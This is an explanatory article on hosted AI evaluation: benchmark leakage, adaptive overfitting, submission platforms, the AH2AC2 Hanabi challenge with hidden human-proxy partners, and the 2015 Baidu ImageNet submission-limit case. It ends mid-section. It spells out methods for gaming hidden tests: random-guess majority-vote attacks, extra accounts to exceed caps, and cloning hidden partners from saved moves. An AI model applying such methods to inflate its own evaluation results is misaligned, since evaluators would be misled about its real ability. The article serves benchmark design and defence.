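# Hosted AI evaluation: access keys, limited runs and withheld test data

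## How hosted evaluation works and how it fails

A hosted evaluation is a test of an AI system that an organiser runs on its own machines, or otherwise under its control, so that entrants never hold the full test. Entrants may be university teams in a contest or companies that want a published score for a new model. The organiser withholds the answers, the questions or the game opponents, and entrants reach the withheld part only through a login, a server or a supervised run. Entrants must not train their systems on the test set, which is the questions, tasks or games that decide the score.

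Publishing a test in full is simpler than hosting it. Many benchmarks (standard tests that developers use to compare systems) are public, so anyone can download the questions and answers, run a model and report a score. This makes results easy to repeat, but it also puts the test on the web, where developers of language models gather their training text, so models may train on it. *M-GATE* (2026), which presents a language benchmark with a private test set, notes that this risk grows as a benchmark ages. Researchers can sometimes detect that a model has trained on a test, but they cannot undo the training.

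### Leakage

Leakage is any route by which test content or answers reach entrants or a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives an unusually clear example. It covers four public base models, which are language models that have not had the further training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave one of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a few solved examples and one problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, and then let it keep generating text. The model answered the problem and then produced the next four problems in the test set, in order, with their reference solutions and a misspelling of "example" from the original, none of which was in the input.

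The researchers counted a problem as leaked only if the complete question and the complete reference solution both matched. By this measure, 96% of HumanEval had leaked into the ERNIE model, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. They then rescored all four models on twenty benchmarks, giving zero for every leaked item. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last. The adjustment is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items without having trained on them. But it is hard to see how a model could reproduce the typo without having trained on the file.

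*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five routes to contamination and argues that a private test set closes only the one in which the test items themselves enter training. For example, a private clinical genomics exam may never leak, but if it was written from published case reports, those reports are already in the training data, and a model can recall the findings without reasoning. An AI agent with access to the web or a carelessly prepared file system may also find the answers during the test, which no precaution at training time can prevent.

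### Adaptive overfitting and the size of noise

Adaptive overfitting means tuning a system to the quirks of one test set by using earlier scores on it to choose what to submit next. It can happen even if no question leaks. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains the mechanism for contests in which teams submit repeatedly against a holdout set, the data that the organiser keeps back to check their work. The holdout score is a fair estimate of true performance only while the model is independent of the holdout. Once a team changes its model because of an earlier score, the model is no longer independent, and the public score can keep rising while true performance does not improve.

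What the team fits in that case is noise, and the amount of noise is easy to estimate. If a system answers *n* questions and gets a share *p* of them right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score an unlimited test would give. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the example of a fictional model that scores 65.5% on the 5,000 questions of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Its standard error is √(0.655 × 0.345 / 5,000) = 0.0067, or about 0.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 64.2% to 66.8%. With only 100 questions, the same score would have a standard error of 4.8 points, and a lead of two or three points over a rival would be very weak evidence that the model is better.

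The formula assumes that each answer is either right or wrong and that the questions are unrelated. For other scores, such as points in a card game, the variance of the scores replaces *p*(1 − *p*). When questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, the real uncertainty is larger. On one reading benchmark, Miller found it to be three times the figure calculated by treating the questions as unrelated. Comparisons between two models on the same questions can be more precise than the formula suggests, because both models tend to do badly on the same questions. Miller therefore recommends analysing the difference between the two models' scores on each question.

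An entrant can use random guesses to get a high score on a hidden test. Suppose the test has 100 yes/no questions and the server returns only the total. Without reading the questions, a team submits 200 answer sheets filled in by tossing a coin. The totals scatter around 50 with a standard error of 5 points, and about 92 of the sheets beat 50 by luck. The team keeps only those sheets, which average about 54 right answers each. If it then answers every question by majority vote among them, their small advantages add up, and the new sheet should score about 80 on this test. It should score only about 50 on 100 new questions.

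Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, treat this as a design problem for whoever runs the leaderboard, the public table of scores. An older study of real contests, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compares the running scores with the final ones in over a hundred contests on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, and finds little sign of substantial overfitting. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and deliberately broke the rule by picking training settings directly by test score. The scores rose, but in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in their main results, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The ranking hardly moved as long as every model had the same treatment. Most of their searches tried only 30 settings, however, and nobody in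 the experiment was trying to cheat.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) gives a reason not to rely too heavily on that record. A classic contest has one ranking, so entrants learn much only when someone sets a new top score. Language-model benchmarks often publish a score per task, so a submission can be best in many ways and entrants get many more useful hints. Allouah and Duchi attacked four such benchmarks with random submissions and a majority vote, much as in the coin-toss example, and compared scores on the reused questions with scores on questions they had held back. At the 90th percentile of their trials, the gap averaged 8.4 points when the feedback included task-by-task results, against 4.1 when it covered only new top overall scores. The attacks took between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary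 development has the same problem.

### Who sends what to whom

Hanbury, Müller and colleagues' *Evaluation-as-a-Service*, a white paper from a 2015 workshop, sorts evaluations by whether the data are sent to the algorithms or the algorithms to the data. Interactive agents and models that companies rent out over the internet add two more arrangements, and each of the four exposes something different.

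The oldest form of hosted evaluation is prediction upload. The entrant downloads the test questions without the answers, runs its system on them and uploads a file of predictions, which the server scores. Organisers like this because, as *Codabench* (2021) points out, entrants use their own computers. But the entrant has the questions and could answer them by hand, and the organiser cannot see how the predictions were made. Repeated scores can also reveal information about the hidden answers. The organisers of one series of image-recognition contests capped the number of scored entries for that reason. Their retrospective, *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025), mentions some evidence that competitors got round the cap by registering several accounts. The organisers could not prove it and took no action.

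In live play, the entrant's agent stays on the entrant's machines and plays over a network against, or alongside, agents on the organiser's server. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), or AH2AC2, does this with the card game Hanabi. At each turn the server sends what the agent may see, and the agent sends back a move. The entrant never has a copy of the hosted agents, but it sees how they behave and, with enough games, could train its own agent to suit them. A badly designed server could also send too much of the game state, such as cards the player should not see. Organisers can use a similar set-up for data they may not hand out. Hanbury and colleagues describe a 2013 search contest that kept its collection of tweets behind an interface because Twitter's terms forbade redistribution.

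In code submission, the entrant hands over a program and the organiser runs it on the hidden data. At NIST, the US standards institute, one such contest uses trained AI models as its test items. The test software calls the entrant's program once per item, computes the error and posts it to a leaderboard. The entrant's staff never see the test data, but their program reads it and could try to send it back to them. TIRA, a platform for research contests, therefore cuts the internet connection while a submission runs, as *The Information Retrieval Experiment Platform* (2023) describes. A program's results can also leak data. *The Archive Query Log* (2023) put a sensitive collection of search queries on TIRA and withheld every result until the output and the software had been reviewed.

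The entrant also takes a risk, because the organiser now holds its code and, for a trained model, its weights (the numbers that training produced). Companies guard their weights closely, and Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights unencrypted just to keep a benchmark secret.

The remaining option, model queries, is the usual arrangement for commercial systems. The organiser sends its questions to a model on the company's own servers and scores the replies. The organiser keeps the answer key, but the company receives every question in plain text. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of published research which estimated that 4.7 million test samples from 263 benchmarks had reached OpenAI in this way, through services whose terms did not rule out using them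 to improve the models. An organiser can ask for zero data retention, a contract under which the provider does not store the prompts it receives, but as Trask and colleagues point out, the organiser still has to trust the provider to comply. The ARC Prize, a contest built on visual puzzles, uses the term "semi-private" for unpublished tasks that outside companies' models have received during testing.

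### Protective rules, and a platform that applies them

An access key is a secret string that lets one registered team use the evaluation server, so the organiser knows whose run it is scoring and can end that team's access afterwards.

An evaluation budget limits how many runs, games or submissions each team gets on the hidden test. TalentCLEF, a multilingual contest, allows unlimited uploads during development and at most six in the test phase. But a per-team budget does not limit the total across all teams. By 2024 the ARC Prize had reported roughly 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, a figure that *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites as a warning to designers of other contests.

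Organisers can also withhold or delay data. Kaggle scores entries on one part of the test data during a contest and on another part at the end, so tuning to the visible score does not help in the final ranking. Finally, leaderboard rules set how many decimal places the public table shows, which of a team's entries counts, and who can see the table and when. Blum and Hardt regard rounding scores and slowing resubmission as poorly understood rules of thumb. They propose the Ladder, which publishes a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin.

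Few organisers write this software themselves. EvalAI is an open-source platform that receives submissions, passes them to machines for scoring and keeps the leaderboard. It accepts uploaded predictions and also whole agents, which entrants package as Docker images (bundles that hold a program and everything it needs to run). *EvalAI* (2019) explains that agents have to be submitted whole because a fixed list of answers cannot grade a system that acts in a simulated world, so the hidden test has to be a set of unseen environments. An organiser that needs more computing power can connect its own servers and still use the platform for everything else.

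Hosts on EvalAI set the protective rules in a settings file. According to CloudCV's *EvalAI Documentation* (2025), they can limit entry to listed email addresses, cap daily, monthly and total submissions, and show results to the hosts alone, to the team concerned or to everyone. The documentation advises hosts to split the test data, letting entrants submit freely on one part, and even overfit to it, but allowing only a few submissions on the part that decides the winners. The sample file permits five submissions a day and 100 in total during its development phase. If the host leaves the daily limit blank, EvalAI sets it to 100,000.

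## The Hanabi challenge AH2AC2: one access key and one run of 1,000 games

AH2AC2, the Hanabi challenge, is a live-play evaluation with an unusually strict limit of one run of 1,000 games per registered team. Teams cannot download their partners or practise with them. Tin Dizdarević and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, built the challenge to measure how well a program cooperates with people it has never met, without recruiting people for every test. The partners are four programs trained to play like people, which the researchers call human proxies.

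### Hanabi and the 2019 proposal

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, which identifies every card of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand. Discarding a card returns a token to the team. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that fits no stack. The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, so 25 is a perfect score, but a team that loses all three lives scores zero.

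There are too few tokens to describe every card, so good players rely on conventions, which are shared rules that give hints extra meaning. A hint that marks a single card as red might mean "play this card now". Partners with different conventions can fail immediately. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) records a game between two language models, with a reduced deck and a single life. Gemini 3 Pro hinted at GPT 5.2's 1s to get it to play a red 1. The hint also covered a useless yellow 1, which an earlier hint had already marked, and Gemini's reasoning expected GPT to pick the newly marked card. GPT treated both cards as playable, as many human players would, and played the yellow 1, which ended the game with a score of zero.

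In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found the same weakness in agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves. In two-player games, their learning agents averaged more than 20 points with such copies but only slightly more than zero with agents from other training runs. They therefore proposed scoring agents with a held-out pool of partners. An agent would see ten sample games that its partners had played among themselves, play one scored game with them, and then have its memory wiped. This procedure would run at least 1,000 times for each team of partners. They did not supply a standard pool but expected others to.

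AH2AC2 provides test partners that imitate human players, and its organisers keep them on a server. The 2019 proposal asked only that the partners use diverse strategies. Entrants get a few thousand games played by people to train on, instead of the proposal's ten sample games played by the partners.

### How the organisers built the partners

The organisers collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website where enthusiasts play Hanabi. The players in these games follow the H-Group conventions, a published set of techniques that they learn and combine as their skill allows.

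Training began with behavioural cloning, in which a neural network learned to predict a player's next move from the game as that player saw it. Clones tend to make mistakes in positions that are rare in the data. When the three-player clones played with copies of themselves, they scored zero in 66% and 76% of games.

The organisers then improved the clones by reinforcement learning, in which a network plays a very large number of games with copies of itself and adjusts its play to raise the score. Without a restraint, such training drifts towards conventions that no person would follow. The organisers therefore added a penalty for moving away from the clone, so that training minimised

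L = (1 − λ) · L_game + λ · D_KL(clone ‖ proxy)

Here L_game is the ordinary training loss, which rewards higher scores. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the proxy's move probabilities are from the clone's in the same position. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.3.

This produced two proxies for two-player games and two for three-player games. Playing with copies of themselves, the two-player proxies average 22.6 and 23.0 points and the three-player proxies 20.9 and 21.2. All four score zero in fewer than 0.4% of games. The improvement made them play slightly less like people. On unseen games, the two-player proxies both predict 63% of people's moves, 3 and 8 percentage points below the clones they started from. The three-player proxies predict 43% and 44%.

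A separate experiment in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* shows that the penalty keeps a clone's play closer to human play during reinforcement learning. The clone predicted 67% of human moves before this training, 33% after training without the penalty, and 61% after training with λ at 0.13. With the penalty, its average score when playing with a copy of itself still rose from 19.5 to 23.4.

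The organisers published 3,079 of the games, about 2% of the total. Of these, 1,858 have two players and 1,221 have three. The remaining games and the proxies are private. If entrants could download the proxies, they could train with them for billions of turns and produce agents that play well only with those four programs. The small public sample also favours methods that learn from little human data, which matters because few fields have a large record of people working together.

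### From registration to the leaderboard

The procedure, as set out in the paper and in AH2AC2's *Evaluation*, a page of the challenge's documentation, has six steps.

1. The team registers the experiment it plans to run, using a form on the challenge website.
2. The organisers check the form for completeness and for compliance with the guidelines.
3. They send the team two access keys. The test key opens a practice server, with no limit on use, where the partners make random moves. The connection works exactly as in the real evaluation, so the team can find its bugs without learning anything about the proxies.
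4. The team starts its scored run with the evaluation key. Its agent plays 1,000 games from the team's own computer, and the server sends it only what a player in that seat could see.
5. After the games, the team gets limited access to an optional second test, in which the agent predicts people's moves in withheld games.
6. The results appear automatically on a public leaderboard.

The order of steps 4 and 5 protects the main test. The prediction test uses 858 withheld two-player games and 221 withheld three-player games. At each turn the agent receives the history of the game so far, which can include the answer to an earlier question. An entrant that saved these histories could reconstruct much of the test data, but only after its agent had finished playing with the proxies.

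Pre-registration comes from medicine and psychology, where researchers file a plan before they collect data so that they cannot later choose whichever analysis gave a good result. In AH2AC2, most of that protection comes from automatic publication, which prevents a team from running the test quietly and reporting only a good score. Registration provides less protection, because none of the published steps compares the finished agent with the plan. According to AH2AC2's documentation, registration helps the organisers understand and plan for the team's approach.

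The sources differ on how much evaluation a key allows. According to the paper, the key "allows a one-time evaluation run, strictly limited to 1,000 games", and AH2AC2's announcement repeats this. According to the documentation, the evaluation key has "a limited number of uses". An appendix to the paper gives a total of 2,000 games for each agent, 1,000 with two players and 1,000 with three. These statements may be compatible, for instance if a key has one use for each number of players or allows a restart after a lost connection. But a key that allowed several full runs would make adaptive overfitting possible.

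### The first leaderboard

The organisers ran several known methods as baselines. The last two rows of the table are reference points that used the withheld data.

| Method | How it works | Two players: mean (median) | Three players: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBL, level 4 | Off-belief learning: trains without human data, starting from the literal meaning of hints | 21.04 (22) | not run |
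| BR-BC | Trains to be a good partner for a clone of the public games | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| FCP | Trains with 36 self-taught agents, saved at several stages | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
| OP | Other-play: self-play that discourages arbitrary conventions | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| HDR-IPPO | Follows the proxies' own recipe, with public games only | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
| IPPO | Plain self-play | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
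| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions | Language model, given the rules and the H-Group conventions | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model, given the rules only | 5.43 (0) | 14.38 (18) |
| BC | Clone of the public games | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |
| BR-BC, unrestricted | As BR-BC, with a clone of the full dataset | 22.59 (23) | 18.80 (19) |
| Human proxies | The hidden partners themselves | 22.76 (23) | 20.86 (21) |

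The best two-player agent, OBL, used no human games. The organisers think this exposes a gap in research, since existing methods could not produce a better agent from 1,858 human games.

The unrestricted BR-BC agent uses the same method as ordinary BR-BC but learns from the full dataset. It scores 3.2 points more with two players and 6.9 more with three. An entrant who obtained the withheld games could expect to gain roughly that much.

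The prediction test ranks the methods quite differently from the live games. Its score is the cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the agent gave to the move the person made. Lower is better, and random guessing among the 20 possible moves in a two-player game would score log 20, or about 3.0. The clone of the public games does best of the ordinary entries, at 0.86, although it is the worst partner in the table. BR-BC is the second-best partner but scores 10.82, much worse than guessing. It evidently suits human-like partners without playing as they do, so the prediction test cannot replace live games.

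### What 1,000 games can settle

The standard error of an average game score is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *n* is the number of games. The proxies' average scores with copies of themselves have a standard error of 0.03 over 5,000 games, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.1. Over 1,000 games, an agent with the same standard deviation would have a standard error of 2.1/√1,000, or about 0.07 points.

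Agents that often lose all their lives are much harder to measure. Suppose an agent scores zero in a third of its games and 21 in the others. Its average is 14, close to several entries in the table, but its standard deviation is 9.9 and its standard error over 1,000 games is 0.3. Two such agents would need to differ by about 0.9 points for the difference to be convincing. FCP and OP are only 0.1 apart on the two-player leaderboard, which is too close to rank one above the other.

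OBL's 1.63-point lead over BR-BC is very unlikely to be due to chance. Scores lie between 0 and 25, so an agent with mean *m* cannot have a variance above *m*(25 − *m*). Even if both agents had the largest possible variance, the standard error of the difference between their means would be 0.44 points.

DeepSeek-R1's first place in the three-player table could be due to chance. The organisers lacked the time and resources to run it for 1,000 games, so it played only 100. Its mean of 14.62 and median of 18 suggest that it scored zero in about a quarter of them and averaged around 19.5 in the rest, which would make its standard error about 0.84. HDR-IPPO, third behind DeepSeek-R1's two entries, has a mean of 14.03 and a standard error of perhaps 0.25. The lead of 0.59 would then be about two-thirds of the standard error of the difference.

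This estimate depends on a guess about the spread of the scores, but the conclusion holds without that guess. The mean and median of any set of numbers differ by at most one standard deviation. DeepSeek-R1's mean and median differ by 3.38, so its standard error over 100 games is at least 0.34, and the lead is at most 1.75 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. By the rough estimate, a lead of 0.59 would have fallen short of that threshold even over a full run of 1,000 games.

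The conventions prompt raised DeepSeek-R1's score by 4.5 points with two players, at least 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, but changed it very little with three. The rules prompt printed in the paper contains an error that may have lowered the model's scores. It gives the team three hint tokens and eight lives, the reverse of the real numbers, and then states that losing all three lives ends the game.

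These standard errors measure only the variation from how the cards are dealt. Each score comes from one trained agent, and another training run of the same method might do better or worse. The organisers trained the IPPO and FCP agents only once. The scores also depend on only two partners for each size of game. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained agents for another cooperative game, Yokai, and found that the scores of independently trained pairs tended to fall into separate clusters. They trained eight copies of each agent to find all the clusters. The AH2AC2 proxies probably vary less, because the same human data constrain them, and they play about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. But a third proxy could still shift the scores by more than the standard errors suggest.

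### Language models in Hanabi in 2026

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models in Hanabi games with two to five players. The best models, including OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok-3-mini, averaged about 15 to 18 points. DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.2 with two players, compared with 5.43 or 9.91 in AH2AC2.

Much of that gap may come from the rules of the two tests. Ramesh and colleagues had each model play with copies of itself, so all players read the same prompt and reasoned in similar ways. They also let a team that lost all its lives keep its points, whereas in AH2AC2 such a team scores zero. DeepSeek-R1's two-player median in AH2AC2 was zero, so it scored zero in at least half of those games. Each average that Ramesh and colleagues report comes from ten games. If the standard deviation of scores were 3 points, the standard error would be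 nearly one point, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

They also tried mixed teams, with one Grok-3-mini among weaker o4-mini players, and these scored between teams made up of only one of the models. That is better than the collapse Bard and colleagues saw in agents trained only on Hanabi, though it covers only one pair of models. All these models are well behind current ones. Scores from tests of this kind can't be compared directly with the AH2AC2 results, because the partners, the scoring and the number of games all differ.

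### What an entrant can learn from its own run

A two-player game on hanab.live lasts about 66 turns, and the partner makes half the moves. Over 1,000 games, the entrant therefore sees roughly 33,000 moves by the hidden proxies, and nothing prevents the entrant from saving those moves and training a copy of the proxies on them.

The copy would play poorly. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) trained a clone on 1,700 of the public AH2AC2 games, a total of over 100,000 moves. When it played with itself, it scored zero in practically every game. They also trained a clone of an off-belief agent, which is closer to the case here because it copies a program. That clone scored zero in 97% of games after training on a similar amount of data.

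But a clone can be useful without playing well. The clone of the public games averages 2.12 points with the proxies, yet BR-BC, which trained with that clone, averages 19.41. An entrant could use the saved moves to make such a clone more like the proxies, train a new agent with it, and return for another run. The saved moves are nearly worthless only because an entrant gets a single run, so it matters whether the key really works only once.

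A team could also try to register twice, much as a team in the 2015 ImageNet contest used extra accounts to get around a submission limit. Human review of each registration makes this harder than opening a free account, but a colleague at another university could probably pass it. Reporting the better of two runs by the same agent would gain the team little. On average, that score beats the agent's true average by 0.56 standard errors, which is 0.04 points for a steady agent and 0.17 for an erratic one. Even the best of ten runs would gain less than half a point on average. The larger danger is that the team learns from its first run and trains a new agent for the second.

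The organisers also have little control over how entrants run their agents. Bard and colleagues wanted the agent's memory wiped after each scored game, but an AH2AC2 agent runs on the team's own computer, where it could keep learning during the 1,000 games. The server also cannot detect whether a person is choosing some of the moves.

### The withheld games came from a public website

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) downloaded the 1,500 most recent two-player games from hanab.live for *The Convention Gap*, using the site's public interface on 21 February 2026. Outsiders can therefore get games from the site, though this does not prove that they can get the older games that AH2AC2 withholds. Fukushima and Puphal compared the download with the 1,858 public AH2AC2 games and found none in common.

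However, an entrant could build similar proxies without the same games. The paper gives the proxies' network sizes, learning rates and penalty weights, so anyone who gathered enough new games from the same community could use those settings to build close approximations and train with them without limit. The unrestricted BR-BC result suggests how well this might work. If the older games are also available, an entrant could look up the answers to the prediction test.

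Keeping the proxies secret stops entrants from training with the exact programs used to score them, but it doesn't enforce the limit on human data, which relies on entrants' honesty. The organisers could make cheating easier to spot by requiring teams to publish their training code and data with each score.

### Proxies and people

A high score in AH2AC2 shows that an agent plays well with the proxies, but not that it would play well with people. The organisers say the ultimate check is to have people play with the proxies and compare this with playing with other people, which they leave to future work.

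Their evidence so far is indirect. The two-player proxies predict many human moves and give hints about as often as people do, on 45% and 48% of the turns when they could, compared with 47% in the human games. The organisers also checked each move of one proxy game and found that 88% followed the H-Group conventions.

Fukushima and Puphal give a reason to doubt that averages of this kind are enough. They compared how often plays failed with how often they would be expected to fail if players used only the literal content of the hints. The clearest human convention in their data is the finesse, in which a player infers from a hint about one card that a different card, which has received no hint, is safe to play. In 193 such plays on hanab.live, the expected failure rate was 70%, but the actual rate was 6%.

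A model trained to imitate play in the public AH2AC2 games learned common conventions, such as playing a card that a colour hint has just marked, but not the finesse. After a colour hint to a different card, people's plays failed 61 percentage points less often than the literal information implied, while the model's failed slightly more often than implied. The model probably missed the finesse because plays that follow a hint to another card make up only about 2% of plays in the public games.

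The hosted proxies may well be better. They learned from about 60 times as many two-player games and then went through reinforcement learning. Fukushima and Puphal did not test them, but in their other experiments, clones came closer to the original when they had more data. Off-belief agents, the best two-player entry on the leaderboard, hardly ever make finesse plays. If the proxies do not make them either, AH2AC2 cannot detect that the leading agent lacks a skill that experienced human players expect.

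The training data also represent a particular kind of player. None of the public games ended in the loss of all three lives, and those in the sample that Fukushima and Puphal used average 23.45 points. Their own, less selective sample from the same site averages 18.52. Some of the players may be bots. Known bots played in 457 of the 1,055 complete, usable games in the February 2026 download. The public AH2AC2 games do not include player names, so outsiders cannot screen them for bots in the same way.

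Researchers can test agents directly with people, though on a small scale. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) includes a study in which 94 people each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Each agent therefore played 188 games, less than a fifth of the number in an AH2AC2 run. In larger collections, a few people can account for much of the play. Two of the 228 participants made 53% of the human plays in a set of 2,040 human–AI games that Fukushima and colleagues analysed.

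Tests with people also measure things that cannot be measured with the proxies, such as which agents people prefer. According to Fukushima and colleagues' review of earlier work, people preferred rule-based Hanabi agents to agents trained by reinforcement learning even when the scores were similar. Researchers who study the cooking game Overcooked often test agents with both proxies and people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), for instance, pairs its agents with a cloned player and, separately, with real people, who rate how smoothly the teamwork went. The same approach would suit AH2AC2. The proxies could narrow the field, and people could then play with the best few agents.

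### Dependence on the server

New agents can get an AH2AC2 score only while the organisers keep the proxies running. If the server closed, nobody outside the group could recheck old results either, whereas anyone can rerun a public benchmark years later. The leaderboard also gives only means and medians, although Bard and colleagues had asked for standard deviations, so readers have to estimate the uncertainty.

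Research in 2026 has used the challenge's public games more than its server. Fukushima and Puphal analysed those games and trained their own clones on them. Ramesh and colleagues cite AH2AC2 as a first step towards human–AI collaboration, but paired their models with one another. Wolski and colleagues, two of whom also worked on AH2AC2, trained 176 agents to play Yokai and paired the competent ones with one another. Such a study needs far more pairings than one run per registered agent would allow.

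## ImageNet in 2015: a submission limit evaded with extra accounts

A cap on runs per team works only if the organiser can tell which runs belong to the same team. In May 2015, the organisers of ImageNet, then the leading image recognition contest, traced at least 200 submissions from at least 30 accounts to one group at the Chinese search company Baidu.

### The test server

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. The annual contest built on it began in 2010, and its best-known task is to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including 120 breeds of dog. From 2012 entrants received about 1.28 million labelled images for training, another 50,000 labelled images for checking their work (the validation set), and 100,000 test images without labels. A program may name five categories for each image, and its top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five is right.

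*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that the organisers had entrants upload predictions because publishing the test labels would have left too much room for overfitting, and running every entrant's software on so many images was not feasible. After each contest they kept a server open all year so that researchers could test new systems, with a limit of two submissions per team per week to discourage tuning on the test data. The January 2015 text of the paper adds that "we have never had a problem with researchers abusing the system", although Baidu's run of submissions had begun two months earlier. The test labels are still withheld on the server, according to an evaluation card in *Eval Factsheets* (2025).

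The submission limit mattered more as scores improved. Between 2012 and 2014 the winning error fell from 16.42% to 6.66%, and the winner's lead over the next team shrank from almost ten percentage points to 0.66. Companies then began to publish new records between contests. Baidu reported 5.98% in January 2015, in a paper on Deep Image, a system that ran on a purpose-built supercomputer. According to AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015), Microsoft followed with 4.94% on 6 February, below the 5.1% error rate usually quoted for people. Google reported 4.8% five days later, and Baidu 4.58% on 11 May. South China Morning Post's *Baidu supercomputer beats Google and Microsoft in image recognition test* gives Google's figure more exactly as 4.82%, which puts Baidu's lead at 0.24 points, or 240 of the 100,000 test images.

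### At least 30 accounts

The organisers noticed the irregularities on 14 May, three days after Baidu announced its record. In their first notice to entrants, on 19 May, they reported that an unnamed group had created several accounts to get round the limit (ImageNet, 2015). In a fuller statement on 2 June, they named Baidu and reported that its team had submitted at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 times in five days in March (ImageNet, 2015). One account that kept to the limit could have made about 48 submissions in those 24 weeks.

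The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's. They also worried that any new Baidu entry would build on what the team had learned, so they asked the team not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months. News reports called this a ban, although the organisers had worded it as a request.

Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised for what he called a mistake. Baidu then investigated, concluded that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and dismissed him. Wu told AIwire that he had broken no rules. The upload page carried the sentence "Please note that you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week", and he took "you" to mean each person. Under that reading, five authors could have made about 260 submissions in half a year.

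The wording on the page was loose, but Wu's reading does not fit the facts well. Five people would not have needed 30 accounts, and a limit of ten submissions a week would not have allowed 40 in five days. Wu conceded that the team had twice gone over ten in a week. The blogger dswalter's *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* also points out that a per-person limit would reward teams for adding members. The organisers' charts showed that Baidu had submitted more often than all other teams combined, which suggests that no other team read the rule as Wu did.

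It is harder to establish whether the team deliberately fitted its system to the test. In the charts, Dswalter saw three late clusters of submissions with similar scores, the last ending in the record score, and interpreted them as fine-tuning against the test set. In *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence found Wu's account plausible. He distinguished checking test results too often to learn about a model from checking them too often to game the score, and suggested that someone analyse the server's record of the submissions. The organisers had declined to interpret any team's results, to stay neutral. Baidu's team withdrew its paper, *Deep Image*, in July, and the notice gives the reason as "a mistake related to ImageNet server submission".

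The cap applied to each account, and anyone could open another. The organisers took five and a half months to notice, even though one team was producing most of the server's traffic. A team that used fewer accounts and submitted at a steadier pace might never have been noticed. According to *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors*, the organisers of those contests, who suspected the same trick, also asked entrants for written reports and used them to check that entries were valid. Organisers can detect a forbidden method from such a report, but not how many times the team submitted.

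### The best of 200 tries

According to ImageNet's statement, a team with extra submissions can pick the best of many similar systems by test score and use the scores to decide what to work on next. The size of the first advantage is easy to calculate.

Suppose a team submits *k* systems that are all equally good, and that the noise in each score is independent and follows the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The chance that a score beats the true value by more than *z* standard errors shrinks roughly as e^(−*z*²/2), so among *k* scores the expected number that good is about *k* · e^(−*z*²/2). The best score should lie near the point where this number falls to one:

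*k* · e^(−*z*²/2) = 1, which gives *z* = √(2 ln *k*)

The approximation slightly overstates the gain because its tails are somewhat thicker than the normal distribution's. At an error of 4.6% on 100,000 images, the standard error is √(0.046 × 0.954 / 100,000), or 0.066 percentage points. The table gives the approximation, the exact average and the resulting gain.

| Submissions (*k*) | √(2 ln *k*) | Exact average of the best, in standard errors | Gain in percentage points |
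|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 0.10 |
| 48 | 2.78 | 2.23 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 3.26 | 2.75 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 0.21 |

The best of 200 independent tries would look 0.18 points better than it was. Subtracting that from the claimed lead of 0.24 would leave 0.06 points, which is smaller than the standard error of a single score and too little to show that Baidu's system was better than Google's.

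Even a team that kept to the rules would have gained 0.15 points by using all 48 of its permitted submissions in this way, only 0.03 less than with 200. A limit of two submissions a week was too generous to prevent this kind of selection once the leads had become so small.

Baidu's error fell by 1.4 points between January and May, nearly eight times the gain that luck would give the best of 200 submissions, so most of the improvement was probably real. Only the last few tenths of a point, which decided who held the record, are in doubt.

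### Why similar systems gain less

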